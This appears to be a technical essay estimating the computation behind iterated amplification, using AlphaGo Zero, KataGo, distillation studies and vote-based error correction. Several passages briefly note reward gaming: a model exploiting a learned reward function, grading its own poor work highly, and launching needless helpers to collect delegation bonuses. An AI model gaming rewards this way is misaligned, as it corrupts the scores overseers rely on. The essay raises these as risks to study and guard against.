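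Training AlphaGo Zero's network took 64 GPUs and 19 CPU servers, but playing the games took far more hardware. The search for each move lasted about 0.4 seconds, so if a game had 200 moves, one machine would need 74 years to play 29 million games. Finishing in 40 days would take about 670 machines. In matches, AlphaGo Zero used a machine with four TPUs, Google's specialized AI chips.

The final ratings show how well the network had learned to play without search. They use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

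| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion using 176 GPUs. The bare network came within 90 Elo points of it while evaluating each position only once.

The best network so far played games in batches of 25,000, so the 29 million games made 1,160 batches. The program could switch to a better network between batches but didn't always do so, which means there were at most 1,160 rounds. Training saved a candidate network every 1,000 steps, or about 3,100 in all. Each candidate played 400 games against the current best network and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them.

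A win rate of 55% corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points. At 35 points per replacement, even a total gain of 10,000 points would take fewer than 300 replacements. A few more candidates probably passed by luck, because one that was only as strong as the current network would pass a 400-game test about once in 40 tries. So the network that generated the training data most likely changed a few hundred times.

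These rounds overlapped because each training step drew on the latest 500,000 games, which covered 20 batches. The run replaced that entire pool only 58 times. A developer could reasonably count 58 rounds, a few hundred or 1,160.

Silver and Hassabis (2017) say in *AlphaGo Zero* that performance improved by a small amount in each iteration. So a large total gain doesn't require large gains per round. The small gains also mean that hundreds of rounds in Go aren't directly comparable to three or eight rounds that each multiply a language model's effective pretraining. But the Go results do show that search kept helping after the network had learned from earlier searches, hundreds of times in a row.

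In Go, a better starting point saved little training. Silver and colleagues trained a second network on human expert games, and it was the stronger player at first. AlphaGo Zero passed it within 24 hours, roughly a third of the way through the short run. AlphaGo Master used the same method but started from human games and had some hand-built features. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11 after its second run. Pretraining gives a language model a much broader start than expert games gave a Go program, so it may save more rounds. But in Go, improvement was fastest in the early rounds, which are the ones a better start would skip.

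### Why AlphaGo Zero levelled off

According to Forethought, after 40 days the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the results of its own search. At that point, search still added 2,130 points. Some of the difference came from giving the final program five seconds per move, about twelve times longer than in training. But the amplified player was still much stronger than the network, which had much left to learn from it, so distillation was the bottleneck.

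One possible reason is that the network was too small. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) estimated the best network size for a given amount of computation from experiments with Connect Four and Pentago, two much simpler games. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used networks much smaller than this estimate. Both also improved very little late in training, whereas a fixed amount of computation is best used to train a larger network and stop long before it levels off. Go differs from those games in many ways, so the estimate may not apply to it. If it does, many of AlphaGo Zero's later rounds used computation that would have been better put into a larger network.

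### How much cheaper the process became

The computation needed for self-play in Go fell quickly once people worked on reducing it. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which also started from random play and surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation.

| | Hardware | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (Go) | 5,000 TPUs | several days | about 41 TPU-years |
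| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs | 13–14 days | about 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | about 27 GPUs | 19 days | about 1.4 GPU-years |

KataGo played 4.2 million games and produced 241 million training examples. Training made a new candidate network after roughly every million examples, so there were about 240 candidates, compared with 3,100 in AlphaGo Zero's long run. The two programs didn't aim for the same strength, but the difference in candidates suggests that the number of rounds needed depends heavily on how well each round is designed.

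To test the main changes, Wu removed them one at a time in shorter runs and measured how much longer training took to reach the same strength without each one.

| Change | Factor |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who would own each point on the board | 1.65 |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60 |
| Go-specific inputs and rules | 1.55 |
| Varying the size of the search | 1.37 |
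| Predicting the opponent's next move | 1.30 |
| Exploring unusual moves without learning to play the bad ones | 1.25 |

Together the changes account for a factor of about nine. Wu thinks this is an underestimate, because several were still becoming more useful when the test runs ended. He attributes some of the remaining difference to infrastructure and implementation.

The most effective change, training the model to predict who will own each point on the board, has a clear counterpart in iterated amplification. When a player loses because it misjudged one corner, these predictions help show which part of the board was to blame, which the final result can't do. Wu suggests that whenever a result is built from parts, training the model to predict the parts is likely to help. Amplified answers are built from parts by design. In the 2018 experiments, X learned only from original questions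 and final answers, but a developer could also train it to predict the coordinator's conclusions about cost, usefulness and risk. These extra targets take almost no computation to produce because the team has already worked them out.

Varying the size of the search could also help. KataGo searched thoroughly on a quarter of its turns and quickly on the others, and it trained only on the thorough searches. The quick searches let it finish more games, which gave it more results to learn from. An amplified system could similarly break a few questions into two or three levels of subquestions and answer the rest with a single call.

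It is unclear how much of this would transfer. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) notes that even among board games, the usefulness of KataGo's methods depends on the game.

### What Go supplied

AlphaGo Zero was given the exact rules of Go, so its search could compute the position that would follow from any sequence of moves. It could also play both sides, and it could treat rotations and reflections of the board as equivalent, which gave it eight versions of every position. An amplified system working on a transit plan, however, has no exact simulator of a city.

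A game of Go also ends in a win or a loss, unlike a transit plan. One commenter on Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* points out that somebody wins a simulated game even when both players move at random, so the program always gets some signal from outside its own judgment. Another commenter agrees that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded, and more likely to be stable, than iterated amplification in general.

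AlphaGo Zero could go through hundreds of rounds because each game tested its estimates against a real result. Without that test, mistakes can pass from one model to the next and build up with each round. A developer working on open-ended questions may therefore prefer a few large rounds to many small ones, even though small ones take less computation.

Self-play also creates a natural curriculum from easy to hard, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains. The opponent was always about as good as the player, so the games got harder as the network improved. A developer of iterated amplification has to create this curriculum by hand, by choosing questions that the current model can almost answer.

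Ladders, long sequences of forced captures that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human Go players learn, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training. A ladder's game tree is narrow but very deep, which may make it hard for a network to judge in a single pass. If that's the reason, some questions that look simple to a human coordinator could take a great many rounds of distillation.

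### Language models trained on their own output

Repeating the cycle achieves little unless something makes the training answers better than the model's own. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained language models on text from their predecessors, with no amplification step. They started each series by giving a model one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or a superstitious belief in luck, then measured on a 100-point scale whether the trait grew stronger.

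The traits mostly faded or stayed the same. With enough training examples, one trait lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing. When the models trained on free-form documents, the trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials, and small changes could reverse the result. In one series of chat models, the belief in luck grew with 24 starting examples but almost disappeared with 26. When traits did grow, the writing usually got worse. For example, one model reached nearly the maximum score for luckiness by producing mostly lucky emojis.

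Another setup did produce steady growth. Roe and colleagues trained a model to prefer its latest answers to those of the original model, then repeated this from the updated weights. In many runs, the trait kept getting stronger until it reached an extreme. When they restarted from the original weights each cycle, the trait grew in only one case, and that growth stopped after the second cycle.

These experiments serve as a control for iterated amplification. When each answer comes from a single call, the loop usually makes no progress, so the gain in each round has to come from the extra calls. A round in which the team is no better than the model is wasted. The results also suggest that changes, including unwanted habits, accumulate more easily when each round continues from the previous model's weights, as it did in AlphaGo Zero.

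But these results are about traits, and a model can become more superstitious without getting better at answering questions. They therefore can't supply the number missing from the capability estimate, which is the fraction of an amplified team's gain that a language model keeps after distillation. To measure it, a developer would have to test the model alone, the team, and the distilled model on the same questions, and repeat the comparison for several rounds.

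### What sets the pace

Christiano's post on AlphaGo Zero describes the network as chasing a "moving target". As the network improves, the search it guides also gets stronger, so the network always has something better to imitate. If the target stays well ahead, the model's learning speed limits progress, and making the team much stronger would save few rounds.

Results from AlphaGo Zero and KataGo are consistent with this. AlphaGo Zero's network stopped improving while search was still far stronger than the network. Several of the changes that most reduced KataGo's training computation made its network learn more from the same games.

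However, Wu reports that when the search is too small, it usually picks nearly the same moves that the network would have picked anyway, and the network hardly improves. Informal tests by another developer suggested that the best search size for learning moves was close to AlphaZero's 800 simulations. Similarly, a team of three or four calls might answer a hard question so much like the model alone that the model has almost nothing new to learn from the answer. Once a team is large enough to avoid this problem, enlarging it further probably brings diminishing returns, and better training methods are the more promising way to save rounds.

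### How the process could stall

Forethought lists several ways the loop could fail for language models. It might level off quickly. Each new model might need many more parameters than the last. Each step might take too long, there might be too many steps, or the engineering problems might take years to solve.

AlphaGo Zero plateaued far above human level, but it could always learn from who actually won each game. A language model that judges its own work lacks that signal and could plateau much sooner.

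Increasing the number of parameters would increase the computation needed for every later round. If each model had to be 10% larger than the last, twelve rounds would take 1.8 times as much computation as they would at constant size. If each had to be twice as large as the last, they would take 341 times as much. KataGo's network grew in three steps, until each evaluation took about 24 times as much computation as at the start. Using small networks for the early training helped keep the total down. A developer who starts with a frontier language model would already need enough computation for a large model in the first round.

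The number of rounds that is practical depends on how much work each round takes. A few hundred rounds were manageable for AlphaGo Zero because it could generate a batch of 25,000 games in under an hour. That many rounds would be much less practical if each required a large new set of carefully researched answers and a separate training job.

KataGo's engineering savings came two years after AlphaGo Zero, and a first attempt with language models would probably be inefficient too. Small experiments could roughly indicate how inefficient. In Hex, Jones found that the minimum computation for perfect play rose sevenfold with each increase in board size, and that results on small boards accurately predicted those on larger ones. A developer could similarly measure how the number of rounds grows with question depth before paying for a full run. Jones cautions that the smooth pattern might be peculiar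 to Hex, which has very simple rules.

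## The computation spent on producing training answers

Every round of amplification needs training answers. Producing them can take much less computation than training on them, or many times more. The ratio depends mostly on how long the model reasons before it replies and how often each answer can be reused.

### From question to training example

For the transit question, the coordinator and three copies of the current model first produce a verdict. The system stores the verdict with the question, and can also keep the whole transcript to train the coordinator's imitator. The trainer later retrieves the question and verdict and adjusts the model to make it more likely to give that verdict directly. It may reuse the pair several times before discarding it. Storage takes almost no computation, so nearly all the computation goes into generating the text and training on it.

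### The ratio of generation to training

A target with b subquestions takes b + 1 calls, so the cost identity gives

generation / training = (b + 1) · v · T · 2N / (E · S · 6N) = (b + 1) · v · T / (3 · E · S)

N cancels because the same model generates the text and trains on it, so the ratio doesn't depend on model size. The ratio for the transit question is 4/3, which matches the earlier sum. The table shows variations on that example, with no repeated calls (v = 1).

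| Case | Calls | Tokens per call (T) | Tokens trained on (S) | Passes (E) | Ratio | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit question | 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Ten training passes | 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.13 | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Ten subquestions | 11 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 3.7 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Long reasoning | 4 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 27 | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Long reasoning, ten passes | 4 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 2.7 | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ |
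| Long reasoning, all of it trained on | 4 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ |

When models reason at length, T matters more than any other term in the formula. The figure of 20,000 tokens is illustrative, and many tasks need fewer. *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (Singh, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) reports that on tasks with many steps, models write three to six times as many tokens with reasoning as without it. That would put the transit ratio between 4 and 8.

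In much of this reasoning, the model works out the same procedures again for each task. Singh and colleagues had a coding agent study a small set of past transcripts and write a short guide to these procedures. They then added the guide to the prompt of a model that doesn't reason. This recovered part of the benefit of reasoning, though a gap remained in some areas, such as spreadsheets. A coordinator could use a similar guide to keep its calls short on routine questions.

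The last row of the table has a low ratio but the highest total. Training on the reasoning adds 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per target, and the distilled model then generates 20,000 tokens for each answer, including its answers to subquestions in the next round. Training only on the final answers would take much less computation, but that doesn't always work.

Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, trained five small models on the correct answers to grade-school math problems, without the reasoning. Four of them got worse at such problems. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 88% to 81%. The same kind of training on multiple-choice medical questions improved all five. Luo and colleagues think the math training taught the models shallow links between questions and answers. In iterated amplification, the model has less reasoning to learn to skip, since each round compresses only one level of subquestions,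 but a developer might still have to include a short version of the reasoning in each training answer.

### The 2018 experiment

Only Christiano and colleagues have directly measured these costs for iterated amplification. The table shows how the algorithm they used in place of a human coordinator split each of their five puzzles.

| Puzzle | Question | How the coordinator splits it | Queries to the algorithm |
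|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrangement | Where does an item end up after k repetitions? | Asks about half as many repetitions, twice | 7,000 |
| Variables | What is the value of this variable? | Asks for the two variables that determine it | 6,000 |
| Patterns | What is the total value of all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern with gaps? | Fills the first gap with 0, then with 1, and adds the results | 10,000 |
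| Labels | Which label belongs to the group that contains this point? | Asks for a point on the way to the labeled one, then asks about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another along one-way links? | Asks for the first point on the route, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |

The algorithm could also make simple factual queries, such as whether a link joins two points, which were always answered correctly. These answers gave the system its facts about each puzzle. Training began with small puzzles and moved to larger ones whenever the model, X, matched at least 85% of its targets.

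For comparison, Christiano and colleagues also trained a model directly on the true answers, which a computer can calculate for these puzzles. Iterated amplification solved all five puzzles and needed at most modestly more training steps than direct training. Direct training required tens of millions of correct answers, while the model that imitates the coordinator learned from thousands or tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions.

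Amplification took about twice as much computation per question. Producing a target required 3 to 10 calls to X and as many to the coordinator's imitator, and X trained on each target about ten times. Christiano and colleagues generated the targets on one worker while another trained X, so both methods took the same elapsed time.

If the two models are the same size and all outputs are equally long, 6 to 20 calls and ten passes give a ratio between 0.2 and 0.67, so total computation would be 1.2 to 1.7 times that of training alone. This is somewhat below the reported doubling, probably because Christiano and colleagues compared times rather than operations. Generating text one token at a time usually uses a chip less efficiently than training does, so a call can take about as long as a training pass even though it needs a third of the operations.

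The doubling can't be assumed to hold for language models, because the puzzle answers were only a few tokens long and X didn't reason before giving them. If a language model wrote 20 tokens of reasoning for each token of answer, and was trained for one pass instead of ten, the ratio would be 200 times higher.

Christiano and colleagues point out that the experiment also doesn't show that people can break down interesting real questions, or that a model could learn how they do it. They chose puzzles with known answers so that they could check the results. Nobody has tens of millions of correct answers for the tasks amplification is meant for, so it wouldn't be competing with direct training on correct answers there.

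### When the model chooses how many calls to make

The formula treats the number of calls as fixed, but newer systems let the model set it. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that stores long documents in a programming environment, where the model writes code to search a document, divide it up and call other models on the pieces. One test required comparing pairs of entries throughout a document of 32,000 tokens. GPT-5 managed the work and made its recursive calls to the smaller GPT-5-mini.

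| | Score | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.1 | $0.16 |
| With the environment but no calls | 43.9 | $0.69 |
| One level of calls | 58.0 | $0.33 |
| Two levels | 65.5 | $0.33 |
| Three levels | 76.0 | $0.39 |

Three levels cost about 2.4 times as much as GPT-5 alone. This is far less than a full tree would cost, because the model controlled when it made calls and how much text it passed on. However, much of the improvement came from the environment rather than the calls.

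Costs also varied widely. On another test, using two levels cost an average of $1.10 per question, with a standard deviation of $3.25. The median run cost less than the plain model's, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average. Another model, Qwen3-Coder, made thousands of calls on basic tasks until Zhang and colleagues added a warning to its prompt. A developer producing billions of targets would need a firm limit on calls, which would leave some of the hardest questions unanswered.

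### Using each target more than once

Training on the same target several times spreads the computation used to produce it over those passes. In the long-reasoning example, producing one target and training on it ten times takes 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, while producing ten targets and training on each once takes 1.7 × 10¹⁷. Reuse therefore reduces computation by a factor of about 7.5, if the model learns as much from a repeated target as from a new one.

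Most of the evidence on the computation spent producing training answers comes from reinforcement learning. These systems normally use each rollout, or attempt, for one update and then discard it, as Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*. The model changes quickly, and training it on an older version's attempts can make it unstable.

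Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *ReFlow* that generating rollouts can take around 80% of training time. Their system mixes new rollouts with selected recent ones and adjusts the mixture as training proceeds. It processed training data up to 2.06 times as fast as other systems, with similar or better results. When they instead reused a fixed share of the previous step's rollouts, the model learned more slowly and ended up worse.

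Too much reuse can cancel the benefit. *ExGRPO* (2025) reports the best results with a replay share of 50%, while 75% did worse than using only new rollouts. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reuses rollouts much more, generating them in bulk and then making thousands of updates on them. This depends on controlling the instability that old rollouts cause in particular places.

Answers may be easier to reuse in iterated amplification, because the model imitates a stronger team instead of learning from its own attempts. An old answer remains a good example until the improved team can produce a better one. The main risks are that the model memorizes the answers, or trains on ones that the current team could already improve on. The ten passes in 2018 used small networks and simple puzzles, so they are weak evidence that a large language model could learn as much from ten passes.

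### Reading a document once

Real questions often come with long documents, and reading them can take far more computation than writing the answers. Suppose the transit designs fill a 50,000-token report. The 100-billion-parameter model uses 10¹⁶ FLOP to read it once. If all four calls read the whole report, reading takes 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, fifty times as much as writing the four replies.

The network also has to process the prompt during training, even when it learns only from the answer, so *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) counts the prompt's tokens in every training pass. One training pass over the report takes another 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

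Christiano and colleagues avoided most of this work by dividing X into two parts. One part encoded the puzzle, and the other used that encoding to answer questions. Reusing each puzzle's encoding for many questions and their subquestions made training about ten times faster. If twenty transit questions shared one encoding of the report, reading the report would take only 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per question in production and 1.5 × 10¹⁵ in training.

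However, each batch then covers fewer documents, so the model trains on less varied data at each step. Stored encodings also take up memory, and the system has to recompute them when the model's weights change.

Splitting a task among several calls can undo some of the savings from storage. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with one that could delegate to copies of itself, on crafting tasks in a simulated game. On the hard tasks that both solved, the single agent used 8.6 million tokens and the recursive one 1.2 million. But nearly all of the single agent's tokens came from rereading its own history. With perfect storage, the single agent had to process only about 27,000 new tokens, against 260,000 for the recursive agent, whose copies each started with a fresh context.

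A developer can also give each call only the passages it needs. That reduces reading without storing anything, but a coordinator that hasn't read the whole report may leave out the page about the unstable riverbank.

### Cheaper coordinators and smaller helpers

If a person coordinated the production of every target, human time would be the most expensive part. Even the 24,000 queries for the shortest-path puzzle would take three working years at 15 minutes each. A model that imitates the coordinator removes most of that work, but the developer has to keep collecting human examples because X's replies to the coordinator change as X improves.

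Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a language model can learn this role from fairly few examples. They ran a large model on 750 long-document tasks, collected 2,250 transcripts, and removed those that scored zero or ended after one turn, which left 1,072. They trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on about 1,000 transcripts. They used only the turns in which the large model managed the work, because they expected managing to be harder to learn than answering subquestions, which is much like answering any other question. Training took 48 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and improved the small model's scores by a median of 28%. The trained model was also more than three times faster, because it made better decisions and fewer mistakes.

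More than half of the transcripts failed the first filter, so each one that passed took about twice as much computation as the formula gives. The filter relied on tasks with known answers. The trained model still makes calls when it answers a question, so this experiment distilled only the coordinator, not the whole team.

A weak coordinator could waste the computation spent on the models it directs. GPT-5.2 alone solved 39% of a set of long reasoning problems. It solved 51% when it could make calls and 66% with hints about how to split the problems, so the hints helped more than the calls did.

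Using smaller models as helpers can also save much of this computation. If models a tenth of the size answer the three transit subquestions, producing an answer takes the equivalent of 1.3 full calls instead of four. With ten subquestions, it takes two instead of eleven. But in iterated amplification, the helpers' replies carry forward what the model learned in earlier rounds. A small helper has to learn this too, so each round requires distilling into two models, and the smaller one may be unable to learn all of it.

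Adding more calls can also lower a model's score when the calls are unreliable. On questions about computer code, Qwen3-Coder's score fell from 66% with no calls to 44% with three levels of calls. Zhang and colleagues attribute such declines to syntax errors, which spread from one call to another.

### Amplifying only some questions

Using a team of model copies wastes computation when one copy can already answer the question. Gandhi and colleagues trained a recursive agent and a single agent to find one relevant email in an inbox. The recursive agent learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up. On harder tasks, the recursive agent kept its lead.

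One way to choose which questions to amplify is to let the model try each one alone first. If only one transit question in five needs the team, this takes nine calls (five tr ​​ials and one team of four), compared with 20 for amplifying all five. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar approach. A trained model writes subquestions for every training question in advance, and the main model gets extra guidance from them on questions where all its own attempts fail.

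That works when a computer can check which attempts failed. For transit plans, the developer would need another signal, such as disagreement between several attempts, and would miss questions the model consistently gets wrong. Training on the team's answers may help most on those questions. The developer could reduce this risk by also amplifying a random sample of the questions that look easy.

### Scoring answers instead of writing them

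The amplified team can judge answers instead of writing them. Christiano and colleagues expected that in many important applications, the team's judgments would train a reward function, a model that predicts how good an answer is, and X would learn by reinforcement to score well on it. This could be useful when a good plan is easier to recognize than to write.

It usually takes more computation, because X has to make several attempts at each question and the team has to assess them. With eight attempts at the transit question, and 1,000 tokens for every call and attempt, the sums are:

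| Method | Producing and scoring (FLOP) | Training (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X imitates the team's verdict | 0.8 × 10¹⁵ | 0.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| A full team scores each of eight attempts | 8.0 × 10¹⁵ | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ | 12.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| The team answers the subquestions once, and the coordinator scores all eight | 3.8 × 10¹⁵ | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ | 8.6 × 10¹⁵ |

Sharing the subquestions saves a third of the total, but the team could then miss a flaw that appears in only one attempt. A reward function saves more because the team scores only a sample. However, X could learn to exploit the reward function's mistakes.

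Luo and colleagues had five copies of a model debate each question, then trained a single 8-billion-parameter model on the results. Training it to imitate the debaters' reasoning took about six hours on one H100. The version with reinforcement learning took about 20 hours on eight H100s, or 160 chip-hours, including eight hours on all eight chips to train a model that scored each step of reasoning. These figures exclude the computation for the debates, which every method used.

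Across all the methods, distillation improved the single model by an average of 4.8%. Reinforcement learning gave the most consistent gains, but they weren't always larger than those from other methods. When the debaters were five different models, one small student improved by 0.53 points with imitation and 0.55 with reinforcement learning. Another improved by 1.85 points with imitation and 2.11 with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning took 27 times as much training computation, which is hard to justify for differences of that size.

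In a form of scoring that needs less computation, a teacher model reads the student's answer and rates each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) finds that this takes about the same computation per update as ordinary reinforcement learning. In its experiments, training steps soon became faster because the student learned the teacher's more concise style. In iterated amplification, the coordinator could act as the teacher after reading the replies to the subquestions. For a single attempt at the transit question, this would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, slightly more than imitation.

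This method also needs new text from the student as the student changes. *Beyond Prompt Count* (2026) tested reusing each batch for four updates, with the last three covering only a random quarter of the tokens. The effect on quality varied between settings, so a developer would also have to test how much reuse is safe here.

### Judging every node

If only the final answer is rewarded, a helper that does its subtask well gets no credit when the whole task fails. Gandhi and colleagues instead scored every node in the tree, using GPT-5-mini to judge subtasks that a program couldn't check. On medium-difficulty crafting tasks, scoring every node gave a success rate of 89%, compared with 79% when every helper received the whole task's score.

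Judging every node adds one call per node. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this on cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen that several agents share. There, Gandhi and colleagues' method made 147,800 calls to an outside judge, which read about 4,300 tokens per call and wrote about 110, so judging is mostly reading. If the judge is as large as the model and reads everything a node has read and written, it roughly doubles the computation spent on producing answers.

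Lyu and colleagues reduced the number of outside judgments by teaching the model to judge its own work. Before handing a subtask to a helper, the model writes a short list of weighted criteria for success, which it can't change after seeing the result. When the helper finishes, another call to the same model scores the work against the list. The outside judge only helps train the model to write criteria, by labeling several attempts at the same subtask. The model learns to write criteria that rank the successes above the failures. Of every 20 updates, 16 train the model to do the tasks, two to divide them up and two to write criteria.

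| | Outside judge at every node | Self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the outside judge (kitchen) | 147,800 | 35,800 |
| Tokens the judge read (kitchen) | 634 million | 125 million |
| Success rate (kitchen) | 51.9% | 65.1% |
| Training time (kitchen) | 13 h 8 min | 24 h 14 min |
| Success rate (crafting) | 68.9% | 74.3% |
| Training time (crafting) | 29 h 36 min | 24 h 6 min |

In the kitchen environment, self-evaluation cut outside judging by three-quarters but nearly doubled the training time on the same 16 chips. Writing criteria, applying them and making repeated attempts took extra work, and the agents often had to wait for one another. Training was faster in the crafting game, where more of the work could run in parallel and a program checked the subtasks. Lyu and colleagues tested only a 4-billion-parameter model in two artificial environments, and they warn that a model could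 learn to give itself good scores for poor work.

Rewards for delegation can also inflate the number of nodes. When Gandhi and colleagues gave a bonus for each successful helper, the model learned to launch many helpers on easy, unnecessary subtasks. Training steps took longer and longer, and the success rate eventually collapsed. Basing the bonus on the proportion of helpers that succeeded prevented this.

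Gandhi and colleagues leave open how to train when running a full tree during reinforcement learning takes too much computation. Iterated amplification avoids this problem because it never runs the full tree. It can also work without a separate judge, since the coordinator already decides which replies to accept. But any wrong reply the coordinator accepts can end up in the training target.

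## What it costs to stop errors from compounding

Once a wrong reply is in a training target, the next model may learn the mistake. Voting on the results of repeated calls removes random mistakes with fairly little computation. If each vote is usually right, even a very long computation needs only tens of votes per step. Voting can't remove mistakes that every copy of a model makes, and copies of one distilled model have many mistakes in common.

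### How errors grow

Suppose each node in a tree errs 1% of the time, independently of the others, and the final answer is right only if every node is right. A question with ten subquestions makes a tree of 11 nodes, so the final answer is right with probability 0.99¹¹, or about 90%. If each subquestion has ten subquestions of its own, there are 111 nodes and the probability falls to 33%. With a third level of subquestions, the final answer is right about once in 70,000 tries.

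Distillation replaces the lower levels with a single call, but that call can pass on errors from earlier rounds. Let e_r be the chance that the model errs after round r. Let ε be the chance that a round adds a new error, either because the coordinator combines the replies badly or because the model learns the target imperfectly. The new model's answer can be wrong only if the round added an error or at least one of the b replies was wrong, so

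e_r ≤ ε + b × e_(r−1)

This step uses the union bound. The chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the chances of each failure, whether or not the failures are independent. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) applies this bound to chains of dependent steps.

If the starting model makes no mistakes on the simplest questions, then e₁ is at most ε, e₂ is at most ε + bε, and after R rounds

e_R ≤ ε(1 + b + … + b^(R−1)) = ε(b^R − 1)/(b − 1)

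This is the same kind of sum that counted the nodes of the tree. Distillation removed the exponential from the computation, and it returns here as a demand for accuracy. With ten subquestions per node, guaranteeing a final error rate of at most 1% requires:

| Rounds | Final error, as a multiple of ε (at most) | New errors allowed in each round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 111 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 6 | 111,111 | 1 in 11 million |
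| 12 | 111 billion | 1 in 11 trillion |

The bound describes the worst case, in which any wrong reply ruins the answer. But a coordinator may notice that a ridership figure is absurd, or the figure may be too unimportant to change the verdict. If a wrong reply ruins the answer only 5% of the time, then with ten replies each round adds half of the previous round's error rate, and the total never exceeds 2ε. At 20%, each round adds twice the previous round's error rate, and the total can reach about 4,000ε after twelve rounds. Real training can do much better than the bound. In the 2018 experiments, the model moved to larger puzzles once it matched 85% of its targets, and it still solved all five.

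### Correcting errors by voting

If a call gives the right answer more often than not, a system can repeat it and take the majority answer. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, analyze a more general version. At each step, the system generates c candidates and asks a judge to compare every pair r times. Each comparison picks the better candidate with probability 1/2 + σ. Leaving out an optional filter that discards some bad candidates first, the chance of failing somewhere in L steps is at most

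L × (chance that no good candidate appears + c² × e^(−2rσ²))

The last term, e^(−2rσ²), shrinks exponentially as the number of votes per step, r, grows, so the votes needed per step grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Completing a million steps with 99% overall success requires an error of about 10⁻⁸ per step. That takes about 59 votes per step when each vote is right 90% of the time, and about 920 when each is right 60% of the time. Ten times as many steps would add about 7 votes per step in the first case and 115 in the second.

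Those figures don't include the other terms. With eight candidates, the factor c² raises them to about 71 and 1,130, and there are 28 pairs to compare.

The system can save many votes by stopping early. Under a rule that Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, adopted, voting continues until one answer leads every other by a fixed margin. If each vote is right with probability p and there is one main wrong answer, a margin of a votes picks the wrong one with probability

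1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^a)

and takes about a/(2p − 1) votes on average. Easy steps finish quickly and close ones get more votes. The table applies both formulas to a million-step task and to the tree with ten subquestions per node and twelve levels, again for 99% overall success.

| Chance that each vote is right | Million steps, fixed number of votes | Million steps, stopping early | Twelve-level tree, fixed number of votes | Twelve-level tree, stopping early |
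|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 39 | 5 | 69 | 8 |
| 90% | 59 | 11 | 103 | 19 |
| 60% | 920 | 230 | 1,620 | 400 |

The tree has about a million times as many steps as the other task, yet it needs less than twice as many votes per step.

In iterated amplification, the system votes across repeated calls to the current model, so the model doesn't need to be nearly perfect. If its replies are right 90% of the time and its mistakes are random, 19 votes per call would make nearly every target correct, and the next round would start from clean targets. Setting v to 19 in the cost identity raises the computation needed to produce one target for the transit question from 8 × 10¹⁴ to 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total, including training, would be about eleven times as high as before, which is a large increase from one factor but far less than the exponential growth in the first table.

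### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models could usually write out the whole solution for five or six disks but almost never for more.

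Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini for each move. The prompt included the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The system accepted an answer once it led by three votes, and discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. The run finished with no errors.

Nearly all the computation went into the first three votes on each step, a little over three million usable calls in total, so v was only slightly above three. Voting took so few calls because the model made a mistake only about once in a thousand short responses.

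When each call handles one step, the expected cost grows in proportion to s × ln s, where s is the number of steps. The logarithm comes from the extra votes. But cost grows exponentially with the number of steps in each call, because a vote counts only if every move in it is right. For a million-step task with a 1% error rate per step and a 99% chance of overall success, the formula implies that giving each call 100 steps would roughly double the cost, and giving each call 1,000 steps would multiply it by about 14,000.

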